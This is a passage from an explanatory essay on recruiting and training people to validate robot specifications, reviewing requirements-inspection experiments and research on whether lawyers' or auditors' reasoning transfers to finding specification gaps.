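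The newer standards for machine learning give assessors more to understand, but no new qualification. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers safety requirements, data, testing, assurance arguments and monitoring in use for AI in road vehicles. An assessor therefore needs to know how a gap in the training data could cause a dangerous decision. The standard builds on ISO 26262, which makes the manufacturer responsible for providing competent people. It does not create a licence or a standard examination for people who assess neural networks.

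### Giving reviewers a procedure

Software engineers have tested a cheaper way to improve checking, telling reviewers exactly what to look for and how. In *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) compared three methods by asking 48 graduate students, in teams of three, to find faults in requirements documents. Some students read however they liked, some used a general checklist, and others followed a "scenario", a procedure for finding one class of fault, such as inconsistent data, incorrect functions or missing functions.

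Teams with scenarios found about 35% more faults than the others, while the checklist was no better than reading without a method. Students with a scenario were also no worse at finding types of fault they weren't assigned.

For the grid robot's faulty rule, a scenario for missing requirements could include an instruction to write down the distance requirement that applies at each step. The reader would have nothing to write for steps 21 to 30, so they could find the gap just by working patiently through the steps.

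But studies have not consistently found this advantage. *Further Experiences with Scenarios and Checklists* (Miller, Wood and Roper, 1998) broadly confirmed it, as did Porter and Votta's replication with professional developers. *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques* (Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio, 1997) used the original materials and found no evidence that scenarios helped. A 1998 Swedish replication by Sandahl and colleagues found no advantage over checklists either.

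Fusaro and colleagues had difficulty adapting the materials to students with different skills and a different background, which may be part of the explanation. A procedure written for one group can confuse another or take up time they would have spent thinking, so an employer should test a procedure on its own validators before making it compulsory.

A related method assigns each reviewer a point of view, such as that of the user, the tester or the designer. In *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* (1996), Basili and colleagues tried it with professional developers at NASA. It worked better than their usual method in some comparisons, but the benefit was clearer with general documents than with documents from their own field, perhaps because they already had good habits for reading familiar material. In *Are the Perspectives Really Different?* (2000), Regnell, Runeson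 and Thelin found that students with different viewpoints detected much the same faults. Telling one engineer to read as a parent and another as a cleaner may not produce the variety that a real parent and a real cleaner would.

Meetings after the individual reviews did not improve detection in the original experiment or in the replications by Fusaro's and Miller's groups. In the original experiment, teams found a few new faults when they met but lost about as many that one member had already noticed. Robot validators should probably keep every individual report instead of relying on the faults recorded at the meeting.

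### Would auditors and lawyers do better?

If a procedure can't reliably teach people to find faults, employers could look for people who already have the habit of looking for them. Siu and colleagues raised this possibility after their 2023 experiment. In 2024, Hurley and colleagues proposed that future experiments compare lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants with laypeople and experts in formal methods. Neither team tested the idea, and no one else appears to have published a test since.

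Some of the professions on that list are closer to validation than others. An auditor usually compares what a company did with what the rules require, which is verification. A validator has to find behaviour that obeys the rule but defeats its purpose. Tax lawyers do this when they look for an arrangement that complies with every clause and still avoids the tax, as do lawyers who check how the other side could exploit a draft contract. If the skill transfers at all, people who look for loopholes seem better candidates for validation work than people who look for violations.

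Some evidence suggests that legal training affects general reasoning. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988), in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, studied American graduate students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry. Training in law, medicine and psychology improved students' reasoning about conditional statements ("if A, then B"), but training in chemistry did not. Specifications are full of conditional statements, and trained readers made mistakes with them in the earlier studies of Z.

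However, people often reason well about rules only when the subject is familiar. In *The elusive thematic-materials effect in Wason's selection task*, Griggs and Cox (1982) gave students four cards and asked which they had to turn over to find out whether anyone was breaking a rule. When the rule concerned the legal drinking age, 73% chose correctly, but nobody did with an equivalent rule about letters and numbers. A lawyer who is quick to find a gap in a lease might therefore be no better than anyone else at checking rules about grid coordinates and time limits.

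A study of judges and lawyers had a similar result. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) found that judges largely agreed on how to interpret a statute even when their political and cultural outlooks differed. Lawyers resembled the judges, while members of the public divided along political and cultural lines. But on questions about risks such as climate change, the judges and lawyers divided much as the public did. Their professional judgement seemed to protect them from bias mainly within the law.

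Lawyers also have less practice with physical systems. A contract lawyer may ask what happens after step 20, but a robotics engineer is more likely to know that a wet floor could delay the robot until step 25. Hurley and colleagues suggest that people who know the task domain would probably be more useful participants than novices. If lawyers did score higher, it might be because law schools select people who are already good at this kind of reasoning. An experiment could separate these explanations by comparing lawyers with equally able people from other professions, using both everyday rules and robot specifications.
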